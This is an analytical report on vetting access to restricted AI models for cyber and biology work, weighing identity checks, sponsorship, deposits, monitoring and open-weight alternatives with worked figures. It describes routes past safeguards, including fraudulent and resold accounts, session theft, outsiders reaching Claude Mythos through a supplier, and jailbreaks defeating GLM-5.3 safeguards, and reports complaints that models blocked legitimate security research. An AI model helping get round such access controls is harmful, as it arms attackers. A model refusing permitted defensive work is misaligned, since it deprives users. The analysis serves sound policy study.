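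A researcher's affiliation is still weak evidence about a particular project. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports a case where the people under suspicion were life-science researchers. The main suspect in the anthrax investigation worked for the US Army.

How well an affiliation check works depends on whether the attacker already works at a recognised institution. Suppose, using invented figures, that 70% of legitimate applicants have such an affiliation, but only 20% of outside attackers can obtain one. The likelihood ratio for outside attackers is 0.20 / 0.70, or about 0.29, so the check is quite useful against them. Attackers who already work at an institution always pass, so their ratio is 1 / 0.70, or about 1.4, and they make up a larger share of the people admitted than of the people who applied.

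The check also rejects the other 30% of legitimate applicants, who are likely to include independent researchers, people between jobs, and scientists at institutions the gatekeeper has never heard of. Researchers at good universities in poorer countries may still fail because the developer doesn't support their country or recognise their university. OpenAI makes researchers who change universities submit a new application for credits, which is fair if the institution provides the supervision, but awkward for someone on a series of short contracts.

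### Sponsors, project reviews and supervised rooms

Sponsorship lets a trusted person or organisation vouch for someone who lacks the usual credentials. The academic subsidies already use a mild form of it. The University of Oklahoma's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* explains that students can't apply independently but can join when an approved researcher invites them. Carter and Butchello suggest that funders and research networks could similarly vouch for their members. One small foundation in their case studies saw no need for formal checks because it mostly worked with people it already knew.

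Asking sponsors to vouch for applicants is inexpensive, and a sponsor may know things about an applicant that a certificate doesn't show. But people tend to know others like themselves, so a network based in Boston may overlook a good laboratory in Dhaka. Sponsors also need something to lose, or some will vouch for anyone who asks. A developer could suspend a sponsor's right to recommend people if someone they recommended seriously misuses the access, though a harsh penalty would make sponsors refuse every unfamiliar applicant.

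Project review is a better answer to the Cambridge Analytica problem because reviewers assess the work itself. A reviewer who asked where the data would go and who was paying for the project might have uncovered the consultancy's role. Applicants under the European rules must disclose their funding for much the same reason. An applicant can still lie, and reviewers need enough expertise to notice when a plan makes no sense. They may also be too cautious about unusual ideas, which are often the ones worth studying.

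A supervised facility depends least on the applicant's honesty. One US national laboratory in the NTI case studies lets outsiders use its most sensitive systems, which combine AI models with experiments, only on site and under direct supervision. Another laboratory goes further and doesn't let federal agencies handle its detailed model of how epidemics would spread in the United States. Its staff run the scenarios the agencies request and brief them on the results.

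An arrangement like this would have made it much harder for Kogan to pass on the data. It is also slow and expensive. The epidemic model needs so much computing power that few people can use it, and its developers have trouble publishing because many journals require open access to models. A researcher from a poor country may pass every check and still be unable to pay for the flight or get a visa.

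Remote access through an API can provide some of the same control at a much lower cost. An independent researcher might find a sponsor at a local university, submit a plan for review and use the model only for that project, without downloading it. The developer would learn more about this applicant than about a professor it approved based on an email address. For the few tools too dangerous to offer remotely, the developer could pay the travel costs of approved researchers who can't afford them.

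## Confirming identity and supervising users after approval

Information from a sponsor or a project plan is useful to a developer only if the applicant is who they claim to be and nobody else uses their access. Even then, the applicant may later decide to use the tool for a different purpose.

### How approved access ends up causing harm

| Failure | What happens | How it shows itself |
|---|---|---|
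| False identity | Someone applies under a stolen or invented identity, or behind a front company | Supposedly unrelated accounts share payment details, or the real person denies having applied |
| Stolen account | An outsider takes over an approved user's account | Activity from new places, or charges the owner doesn't recognise |
| Resale | An approved user sells the access to strangers | More use than one person could produce, on unrelated tasks |
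| Sharing within a firm | Colleagues or contractors use access meant for someone else | More users than the firm named, or work outside the named team's job |
| Harmful approved user | The right person misuses the access | Requests drift away from the approved work, or a victim traces an attack back |

The owner of a stolen account will probably report the theft once they notice it. When a user sells an account, both the seller and the buyer want to hide the sale. Sharing within a firm is often innocent, as when a team leader lends a contractor a login to meet a deadline, but afterwards nobody can tell who made which request. An approved user who turns harmful is the hardest to spot, because every login is genuine.

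### What an identity check can and can't establish

An identity check links an account to a real person. OpenAI verifies individuals using a government ID, "know your customer" checks like those banks use, and signals such as the health of the applicant's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Anthropic requires a physical ID, not a photocopy.

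An applicant who passes an identity check probably controls the account and has shown a genuine document that belongs to them. The check can't show why they want access, whether they are acting for someone else or who will use the account next month. Anthropic asks companies for a legal name, an address and a registration number, but a front company would have these too.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 10,000 people apply and 100 of them use someone else's identity. The check stops 95 of those 100 but also wrongly fails 2% of the other 9,900, or 198 people. The likelihood ratio for impostors is 0.05 / 0.98, or about 0.05, which is excellent, but two-thirds of the people who fail used their real identity. An attacker who applies under their own name passes as easily as anyone else, so their ratio is 1.

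The developers don't appear to publish the real error rates. OpenAI has admitted to one fault in its verification process, and responded by removing access from the affected individual Daybreak Blue accounts and inviting their owners to reapply. It apologised, but did not say in its explanation how many accounts were affected or whether any belonged to impostors.

Applicants who fail OpenAI's check sometimes get another attempt. If they remain ineligible, support staff can't override the decision or explain the checks behind it. This secrecy makes it harder for an impostor to learn how to pass, but it also means an honest researcher can't tell whether the problem was a blurred photo or a changed surname. A second review by a person who hasn't seen the first result would help the researcher without telling the impostor much.

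### Fake, resold and stolen accounts

The NCSC's November 2026 advice to defenders, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, refers to illegal resellers. This is the best official evidence that attackers use resold access, but press accounts of the advice give no figures for resale and no case of an attacker using a vetted account.

Many attackers may not need a resold account. Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, says older open models work well enough for many of the groups the company tracks (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). A resold account is worth more to someone trying to break into a well-defended network, where a restricted model may succeed when an open one fails.

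Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Their aim was distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Anthropic does not sell access in China, so the companies used services that resell it. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

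The accounts averaged only about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could match. They looked suspicious mainly when Anthropic compared them with one another, so a developer that reviewed one account at a time would probably miss the network. Some shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times. Variations of one harmless-looking prompt could arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts.

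The companies wanted training data rather than attack tools, but the episode is still relevant to vetted access. Anthropic responded by tightening verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it said were the routes most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. Fraudsters were therefore already abusing access routes meant for researchers before Anthropic announced Mythos.

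Anthropic competes with the companies it accused and supports export controls that would restrict their supply of chips. It said it had identified each company with high confidence, partly from technical records, but outsiders can't check most of those records.

The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026) cites the Financial Times for a claim that several Chinese companies, including Ant Financial, had accessed Anthropic's programming tool without permission. In September Anthropic alleged that Chinese AI labs had used thousands of fraudulent accounts to send their customers' prompts to Claude and pass off the answers as their own. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*, this exposed sensitive military and government data. If so, the labs' customers were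 unknowingly sending confidential information to Anthropic.

Criminals also steal genuine accounts. InternetUA's *Через крадіжку сесій. Anthropic почала примусово виходити з акаунтів користувачів Claude* (2026) reports that malware on some users' computers let thieves take over open Claude sessions. Anthropic logged the victims out, deleted their saved bank cards and refunded the extra charges it linked to the thieves. It did not say how many people were affected. Security researchers have also found criminals selling access to Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini accounts.

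### How outsiders reached Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic meant Claude Mythos Preview only for organisations it had chosen. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access on the day Anthropic announced the restricted release. Bloomberg relied on documents and one unnamed person.

Anthropic did not confirm the story but said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* adds that the company had found no evidence that its core systems were affected. Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome of the investigation.

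A group of users with access to Anthropic's Mythos model included an Anthropic contractor, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The group reportedly used the model regularly, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg reported on it in April.

No entry test for partners could have stopped this group, because its members never applied. They reportedly got in through one of Anthropic's own suppliers. David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, sensibly worried about the partners too, telling Fortune that a leak was "bound to happen" since thousands of people at those companies probably had access. A developer has to control access among its own contractors as strictly as among its customers.

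Lindner's point about numbers still matters when a developer decides how many users to allow. Suppose, using an invented figure, that each person with access has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. A firm with 75 users has a 7% chance of a leak that year, compared with 2.5% for a firm with 25. Across 50 such firms, the chance of at least one leak is 98% with 75 users each and 71% with 25. Limiting the number of users at each firm lowers the risk, but a developer that keeps adding firms should still expect leaks and prepare to find them quickly.

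### Matching controls to failures

| Control | Failure it mainly addresses | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware key (OpenAI, individuals) | Stolen account | Does not protect a session that is already open |
| Default-off setting (OpenAI) | Sharing within a firm | Authorised users can still switch it on |
| Ban on resale and outside use (OpenAI) | Resale | Has little effect without detection |
| Limits of 75 and 25 users (Anthropic) | Sharing within a firm | One harmful person fits within either limit |
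| Short-lived keys (Anthropic) | Stolen access | A thief can do damage before a key expires |
| Background checks (Anthropic, upper tiers) | Harmful approved user | Miss first-time offenders, and firms vouch for their own checks |
| Data retention (Anthropic) | Resale and harmful approved users | Someone has to review the data |
| Power to withdraw access (Anthropic) | Any failure, once Anthropic detects it | Can't recover what the user already has |

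A hardware key is a small device that stores a login credential nobody can copy to another device. OpenAI gave individual Daybreak users until 1 October 2026 to get one. Users who no longer have a qualifying key can lose their approval and may have to verify their identity again. Anyone who recovers an account with a backup code must wait 48 hours, which gives the real owner some time to notice a thief. The key makes it much harder to log in as someone else, but the thefts in September involved people who were already logged in.

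After OpenAI approves an organisation, the looser safeguards stay off until an administrator enables them for particular people or projects. Users of OpenAI's coding app must then switch them on before making a request. This stops a firm's marketing department from automatically getting the security team's access. OpenAI also bans customers from reselling Daybreak or building it into products for outsiders. It accepts API requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from approved network addresses, which makes a stolen key less useful elsewhere.

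Anthropic allows up to 75 people in Red Team Access and 25 in Specialized Access, all from the team named in the application. Administrators of its API console count towards the total. A firm that exceeds the limit in the console loses the special access in every workspace until it is within the limit again. If a firm relies on outside testers, Anthropic wants the testing company to apply separately.

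Defense Access is looser. It has no default limit on users, and on Anthropic's Team plan it applies to everyone in the organisation. A 40-person company with two security specialists would therefore loosen the safeguards for all 40.

An API key works like a password for software. If a key lasts seven days and a thief is equally likely to steal it at any moment, it will have an average of three and a half days left when stolen. Anthropic requires customers to turn off API keys in its two upper tiers, and will stop allowing them in Defense Access from 15 December 2026.

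The login controls don't stop an approved user who later turns harmful. Background checks may reveal earlier offences, but they can miss a lot, as the Army's vetting of Bruce Ivins did. The developer therefore has to look at what the person asks the model to do. A single request for an exploit may be a normal part of a tester's job, so the pattern over several weeks is more informative, just as a pattern of opioid prescriptions is more informative than a single one. For example, a tester whose contract covers one retailer has no obvious reason to examine five hospitals.

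Victims can also help a developer detect misuse by approved users. Martin reports the NCSC's view that current AI attack tools are easy to detect, so a hospital may notice an attack before the developer does. The developer could give victims a direct way to send technical details of an attack, then search its approved accounts for matching activity.

Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Acting quickly limits harm but can also punish innocent people. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts across all of Claude in the first half of 2026, according to 凤凰网's *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), a Chinese news article based on Anthropic's transparency report. Users submitted 398,000 appeals and won 42,000, or about 11%.

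At least 0.4% of the bans were therefore mistakes by Anthropic's own standards. The true share could be higher, because there was only about one appeal for every 29 bans. But many of the banned accounts were probably fraudulent, and their owners had little reason to appeal. These figures don't separate out vetted users, for whom a wrongful ban could interrupt the response to a live attack. When the evidence is unclear, a developer could restore the normal safeguards while it investigates, instead of closing the account.

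### What supervision costs honest users

Applicants give up some privacy before they make any requests. A database of their identity documents would be valuable to criminals, who could use it to find people with powerful tools and try to impersonate them. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping the result of each check and deleting the documents as soon as the law allows.

The prompts may be even more sensitive. A tester working for a hospital might paste in a network plan and details of an unpatched flaw. If the developer stores the conversation, a thief could learn about the flaw by breaking into the developer's systems instead of the hospital's. The tester's contract may also forbid sharing the information with another company.

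Anthropic requires data retention by default to monitor for misuse, including through human review of automated safety flags. Amazon's Bedrock cloud service does not yet support that review, so Bedrock customers can join the cyber programme only if they have an exemption from retention. Organisations that already have an exemption for Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models can use the programme for internal work without Anthropic keeping their data.

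Anthropic also plans Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which would let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control. OpenAI treats an agreement not to retain data as separate from Daybreak approval. A customer with such an agreement must set up Private Safety Processing before using GPT-6 Cyber through the API.

Keeping the records under the customer's control protects confidentiality and still lets an honest firm investigate a dishonest employee. This safeguard is much weaker if the firm is the attacker, because it might delete the evidence. A safer version would prevent the customer from altering the records for a fixed period and let an independent reviewer inspect them after a serious warning. Large organisations may find such arrangements easier to negotiate and run, so wealthier customers could also get better confidentiality.

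### Wealth as something to forfeit

Wealth is a poor sign that someone will use access well, but it could give them something to lose if they misuse it. A developer could take a deposit, require insurance or make users liable for harm. OpenAI's and Anthropic's published entry conditions for cyber access don't include a deposit or proof of insurance, so those programmes can't show how well either would work.

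| | Deposit | Insurance | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the user pays | Before access | Through regular premiums | After harm, if a claim succeeds |
| Most useful against | Resale and careless sharing | Accidents | Carelessness by firms with assets |
| Least useful against | Attackers who expect a large gain | Deliberate harm, which policies often exclude | People who stay hidden or own little |
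| Burden on poorer applicants | High | Moderate, if an insurer will cover them | Low at first, possibly ruinous later |

A deposit discourages resale only if the reseller's expected loss is larger than the gain. Suppose a reseller expects to earn $20,000 and the developer has a 40% chance of catching them. The deposit would have to exceed $50,000, because 40% of $50,000 is $20,000. If better monitoring raised the chance of detection to 80%, a deposit of just over $25,000 would be enough. With a 40% chance of detection, it would take a deposit above $12.5 million to deter an extortionist who expected to make $5 million, and a foreign intelligence service might not care about the money.

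A flat deposit also affects people unequally. Losing $50,000 would barely hurt a bank, while an independent researcher might be unable to raise it. A deposit proportional to income or revenue would be fairer and give the bank more reason to be careful. Someone other than the developer should hold the money and decide disputes, since a developer that could keep deposits would profit from finding violations.

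Insurance spreads the cost and gives victims a better chance of compensation. An insurer that expects to pay for accidents also has a reason to inspect a customer's security. But insured users may take less care, and insurers have little data for pricing a rare attack that harms thousands of people.

Liability requires no money up front, so it excludes fewer applicants, but what a user owns limits how much it deters them. A consultancy with $2 million in assets that causes $100 million of damage can pay for only 2% of it. OpenAI's biology terms make customers cover OpenAI's costs from some third-party claims, which protects the developer more directly than it protects the public.

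Of the three, a deposit best suits resale and careless sharing, where the gains are modest and the developer has some chance of detecting the breach. A university or software foundation could put up the deposit for a researcher who can't afford one. The institution would then have money as well as its reputation at stake, and so a good reason to watch for anyone else using the researcher's account.

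## Calculating what a gate prevents and whom it wrongly refuses

A deposit or an identity check keeps out some legitimate applicants along with some malicious ones. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how many of each it keeps out. Suppose 10,000 people apply to use a restricted AI model and 50 of them are malicious. The developer's test passes 80% of legitimate applicants and 20% of malicious ones.

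### What one test does

The test reduces the number of malicious users admitted from 50 to 10. It also refuses 1,990 of the 9,950 legitimate applicants, or about 50 for each of the 40 malicious users it stops. Its likelihood ratio, the malicious pass rate divided by the legitimate one, is 0.25. Malicious users make up 0.5% of applicants but 0.13% of the people admitted.

This is a fairly good test, yet 98% of the 2,030 people it refuses are legitimate. Refused applicants therefore need a way to appeal, or a less powerful tool to use instead, even when the test works as intended.

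The result also depends on the number of attackers, which no developer knows. If 5 of the 10,000 applicants were malicious, the same test would refuse about 500 legitimate people for each attacker it stopped. If 500 were malicious, it would refuse about 5 legitimate people for each attacker it stopped.

### Replacing it with a wealth test

Suppose the developer switches to a wealth test that is unrelated to intent and passes 12.6% of people. According to Carman and colleagues, that is the share of Americans who qualify as accredited investors, although a few qualify only through a licence.

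The wealth test admits about 6 malicious users, compared with 10 under the original test, so a developer that counted only attackers would prefer it. But it admits only 1,254 legitimate users and refuses 8,696, or 199 for each attacker it stops. Malicious users still make up 0.5% of the people admitted. The test reduces harm only by admitting fewer people, and a lottery with 1,260 winners would stop as many attackers on average.

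If the developer wanted to admit no more than about 6 attackers, it could keep the original test and admit a random 63% of the people who passed. That would let in the same number of attackers as the wealth test but about 5,000 legitimate users, four times as many.

### Why rare catastrophes change the target

Suppose each malicious user who gets in has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, independently of the others. With *n* malicious users, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 39% for 50 users and 10% for 10.

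Stopping 80% of attackers would be a good result for a gate against petty fraud, because losses would fall by about 80%. But a remaining 10% chance of a disaster may be unacceptable. To reduce it to 1%, the test would have to stop 49 of the 50 attackers, or 98%.

The risk also accumulates. If 10 new attackers get in every year, 50 will have gotten in after five years, and the chance that at least one has caused a disaster is back to 39%.

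Screening helps even less when each attacker is more likely to cause a disaster. If each had a 20% chance, cutting their number from 50 to 10 would lower the overall chance from near certainty to 89%. The developer would also have to limit what admitted users can do. In the original example, monitoring that cut each attacker's chance from 1% to 0.25% would lower the overall chance from 10% to 2.5% without refusing anyone else.

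A developer can compare these benefits with the cost of false refusals. Stopping 40 attackers prevents 0.4 disasters on average. If a disaster costs $1 billion, that saves $400 million, or about $200,000 for each legitimate applicant refused. The gate is worthwhile if the average false refusal costs society less than $200,000. If a disaster costs $10 million, the break-even cost per refusal is about $2,000, and refusing a skilled defender could easily cost more. Some of that cost may come from attacks the defender would have prevented.

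### Adding a second test

Suppose the developer adds another test with the same pass rates and requires applicants to pass both. If the tests are independent, 4% of attackers pass (20% of 20%), or 2 of the 50. If the tests measure the same thing, the same 10 attackers pass both, so the second test stops no one else. If the tests partly overlap, between 2 and 10 attackers pass.

If applicants need to pass only one of the tests, fewer legitimate people fail but more attackers pass. Anthropic's entry rules for testing firms work somewhat like this, because a firm needs only one of several kinds of evidence.

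| Gate in the invented example | Malicious users admitted | Legitimate applicants refused | Refused per attacker stopped | Chance of a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0 | – | 39% |
| Original test | 10 | 1,990 | 50 | 10% |
| Wealth test | 6 | 8,696 | 199 | 6% |
| Two independent tests, both required | 2 | 3,582 | 75 | 2% |
| Two independent tests, either sufficient | 18 | 398 | 12 | 17% |

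Requiring a second independent test stops 8 more attackers but refuses 1,592 more legitimate applicants. That is 199 legitimate applicants refused for each additional attacker stopped, four times the ratio for the first test. The second test may still be worthwhile when a single attacker could cause a disaster.

Tests are rarely independent, because a capable attacker tends to be good at passing all of them. Suppose 10 of the 50 attackers are professionals who pass every test and the other 40 are amateurs who pass none. Each test then lets through 20% of attackers, and adding more tests after the first stops nobody else.

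The professionals are probably also more dangerous. If each has a 4% chance of causing a disaster and each amateur has a 0.25% chance, the average is still 1%. But the gate now lowers the overall chance of a disaster only from 40% to 34%, even though it stops four in five attackers.

### Attackers who use an open model instead

The calculations so far assume that a refused attacker gives up. Many could instead download an open-weight model. Suppose all 40 refused attackers do this, and the open model gives each of them a 0.25% chance of causing a disaster. Including the 10 attackers who passed the test, the overall chance of a disaster is 18% rather than 10%. Once an open model is as capable as the restricted one, the chance returns to 39%.

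In cyber security, open-weight models are only months behind closed models, which developers keep on their own servers. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. For open models released from January to September 2025, AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months.

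The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested GLM-5.2 and found its cyber abilities similar to those of a closed model from February (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026).

Z.ai briefly gated its next model, GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai first let only selected security partners use it and planned to hold back the weights for two weeks. GLM-5.3 scores 160 on a cyber index from the research organisation Epoch AI, compared with 165 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted in April. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report these scores in *The Epoch Brief* and warn that some of them come from only a few tests.

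According to Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Epoch AI puts the gap at six to seven months. Epoch AI seems to have counted back from October, when it published the comparison. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, so the gap at release was probably closer to five months.

Open-weight models also have weaker protection against misuse. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues report that simple techniques Anthropic's researchers used to get round GLM-5.3's safeguards worked 64% to 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM's developer, but AISI also found that safeguards hardly hindered its tests of GLM-5.2 and another open model. Price isn't much of an obstacle either. AISI estimated that a long run on the simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for the closed models.

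### When a gate only buys time

These comparisons suggest that a gate on a model's hacking ability gives defenders roughly four to seven months before attackers can download a model with similar ability. The gap may be shorter for other abilities. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models overall on 3 December.

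Defenders benefit from that time only if they finish the repairs. A hospital that takes a year to replace a vulnerable system will still be exposed when the open model arrives. Publishing a fix can also help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. Software makers therefore need to shorten the wait between publishing a fix and delivering it.

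An article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". It argues that governments should focus on securing their own and companies' systems. The argument is persuasive for any given level of ability, since open models have repeatedly caught up.

This argument is weaker for the newest models. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 score 171 on the cyber index, 11 points above GLM-5.3. Claude Mythos Preview was only 8 points above GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had released a month earlier. AISI also warns that its results do not show whether open models will match the latest jumps in ability. A developer can therefore gain time by restricting each new model, even if it can't keep any ability restricted for good.

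If an attacker needs something besides the model, a gate can do more than delay the attack. For example, controls on pathogens and DNA orders may remain useful after a biology tool has spread.

A developer also can't monitor or cut off a refused applicant who switches to a downloaded model. When the evidence against an applicant is weak, limited access under close supervision may therefore be safer than refusal.

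### Whom gates refuse in practice

An average pass rate can hide large differences between groups. Suppose a fifth of the legitimate applicants in the invented example are independent researchers, and 40% of them pass, compared with 90% of the others. The overall pass rate is still 80%, but independent researchers account for 60% of the false refusals.

Developers don't publish a breakdown that would show whether this happens, so most of the evidence comes from complaints. Some complaints are about refusals at the gate, and others are about a model blocking the user's requests.

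Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026), a French news article, reports several such complaints. Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat, said that even inside the approved programmes, answers were inconsistent and limits changed almost daily, which was pushing serious researchers towards downloadable models such as GLM. An unnamed researcher at a smartphone component maker said that Anthropic's tools became almost useless outside its programme once they detected security work.

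Two security professionals writing for SANS, a security training organisation, had no direct access to Mythos. They tried Anthropic's public Fable model instead, and its restrictions soon stopped their work.

These accounts show that the problem exists but not how common it is, since satisfied users have less reason to speak to a journalist. Some people outside the programmes also don't want to join them. Begeek reports that Paolo Stagno, chief technology officer of the security company Crowdfense, finds vetting infantilising, but his team would rather use models on its own machines to look for flaws anyway, so that a sensitive discovery can't leak.

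The evidence on small firms is mostly indirect. Published entry rules favour organisations that can afford audits. Security leaders at some companies without access told Bloomberg Law that they were already trying open-source models, AI agents and more expensive general models as substitutes.

Applicants from disfavoured countries have the clearest case that they were wrongly refused. The US order of June 2026 barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models regardless of their record, and Begeek reported in late July that only approved American organisations had regained access to Mythos 5.

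There are no refusal figures for poorer countries, but the way Anthropic chose its early partners may have put them at a disadvantage. An attack on a typical Glasswing partner could affect 100 million people. Most countries have smaller populations than that, so an attack on a national hospital system could be devastating without reaching that scale. Anthropic said in June that it intended to extend the programme to many more places.

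The harm from a false refusal depends on what the person can use instead. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reports that Aisle, an AI security company, found six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in Curl, a widely used program, while Mythos Preview found one.

The comparison does not show how hard each of them searched or which models Aisle's system runs on, so it is only weak evidence that cheaper tools are good enough. Phil Venables, a venture investor and former Google Cloud security chief, told Axios that companies without Mythos could run ordinary models on their own code and still find many flaws.

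Open models therefore reduce the harm of a false refusal, as they did for Hugging Face in July, and for the same reason they reduce the benefit of a correct one. When the open model is much weaker than the gated one, the gate hinders attackers more but also does more harm to the defenders it wrongly refuses.

### Picking winners among security firms

A gate can also change who succeeds in business. Security firms used to compete mainly through talent, data and infrastructure. Axios argues that access to models now matters too, and that this gives AI companies power over the whole industry. It adds that selective access lets OpenAI and Anthropic make money from dangerous abilities while keeping them away from attackers.

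Suppose two firms bid to test a hospital's network, and only one has an approved account. If the model does weeks of work in a day, the approved firm can charge less and do a better job. The other firm loses the contract and the client reference that might have helped it qualify for an account.

Security researcher Mark Dowd objects to large private companies deciding alone what is acceptable in security, according to Begeek. Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, wants powerful models to be available to "all defenders (not just a few selected ones)", according to the cyber security news site teiss. Delangue's company benefits when people use open models, but a firm that a developer has refused access could make the same argument.

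The AI companies mainly reply that the restrictions are temporary and exist because of the danger. A week before Axios's criticism, Anthropic wrote that it wanted to make Mythos-level abilities generally available, but that this would require safeguards that, as far as it knew, no developer had yet built. Until then, it would give priority to infrastructure providers, maintainers of important open-source software and safety testers. OpenAI likewise says it wants broad access for defenders.

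Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), an independent source, calls it sensible to start with large software makers because AI models work best on widely used software, which those companies can then repair first. This is a good reason to give a browser maker early access to check its own browser, but a much weaker reason to approve one testing firm and refuse its rival, since both would use the model on other people's systems.

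A security firm that one AI company refuses may be able to go to a competitor. Bloomberg Law reports that Google and Amazon Web Services followed OpenAI and Anthropic with security products within weeks. But if every company asks for the same certificates and audits, they will all refuse the same firms. Bloomberg Law also notes that the AI companies' offers appeal to customers who want fewer suppliers, which could take business from independent security firms even if they have access.

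Thompson would open access more widely and punish abuse. In the invented example, that would avoid refusing the 1,990 legitimate applicants but would also admit all 50 attackers, so its success depends on catching them before they do serious damage. This approach suits models used for routine security work better than models that can break into a hardened network without help.

### How to measure a gate

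A developer that wants to replace the invented figures with real ones can start with covert test applications, like the test orders that researchers sent to DNA companies. Suppose an outside group submits 30 applications of the kind an attacker might send, and the developer approves 6. The pass rate is 20%, but with so few attempts the true rate could plausibly be from 8% to 39%. With 200 applications and 40 approvals, the range narrows to about 15% to 26%.

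The result applies only to the tricks the testers try, so they should try different ones, such as a new shell company in one application and a genuine employee with an undisclosed second client in another. A few senior managers have to authorise the test, but the staff who review applications should not know about it. The testers should hand back any access they get without using it.

Covert applications can also reveal unfair refusals. Testers could submit pairs of applications with equally good evidence of skill that differ in one detail, such as the applicant's country or firm size. If the version from a large bank passes 90% of the time and the version from a four-person firm passes 50%, the evidence of skill can't explain the difference. Firm size may still be a legitimate reason if the developer relies on employers to supervise users, but the developer would have to defend that choice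 openly.

Misuse rates by tier measure what happens after approval, but a developer has to adjust them for how much misuse it detects. Suppose it confirms 2 cases per 1,000 accounts in a closely watched tier and 1 per 1,000 in a loosely watched one. If it detects 80% of misuse in the first tier and 20% in the second, the true rates are 2.5 and 5 per 1,000, so the tier with fewer confirmed cases has twice the misuse rate. The developer can estimate detection rates by having testers imitate misuse in each tier and counting how often its staff notice.

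Appeals provide some evidence about false refusals but can badly understate them. In the invented example, the developer refuses 1,990 legitimate applicants. If a tenth of them appeal and half of those win, the developer overturns about 100 of its 2,030 refusals, or 5%, although 98% of the people it refused were legitimate. A better method is to have an independent reviewer reassess a random sample of all refusals, whether or not the applicant appealed, without seeing the original decision.

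Outsiders need published figures to judge what a gate prevents and whom it wrongly refuses. A developer could report how many applicants it approved and refused in each tier, how long they waited, and how many appeals succeeded. It could break down refusals by broad region and size of organisation, and report confirmed misuse separately from accounts it closed on suspicion. It could combine very small groups so that nobody can identify an applicant.
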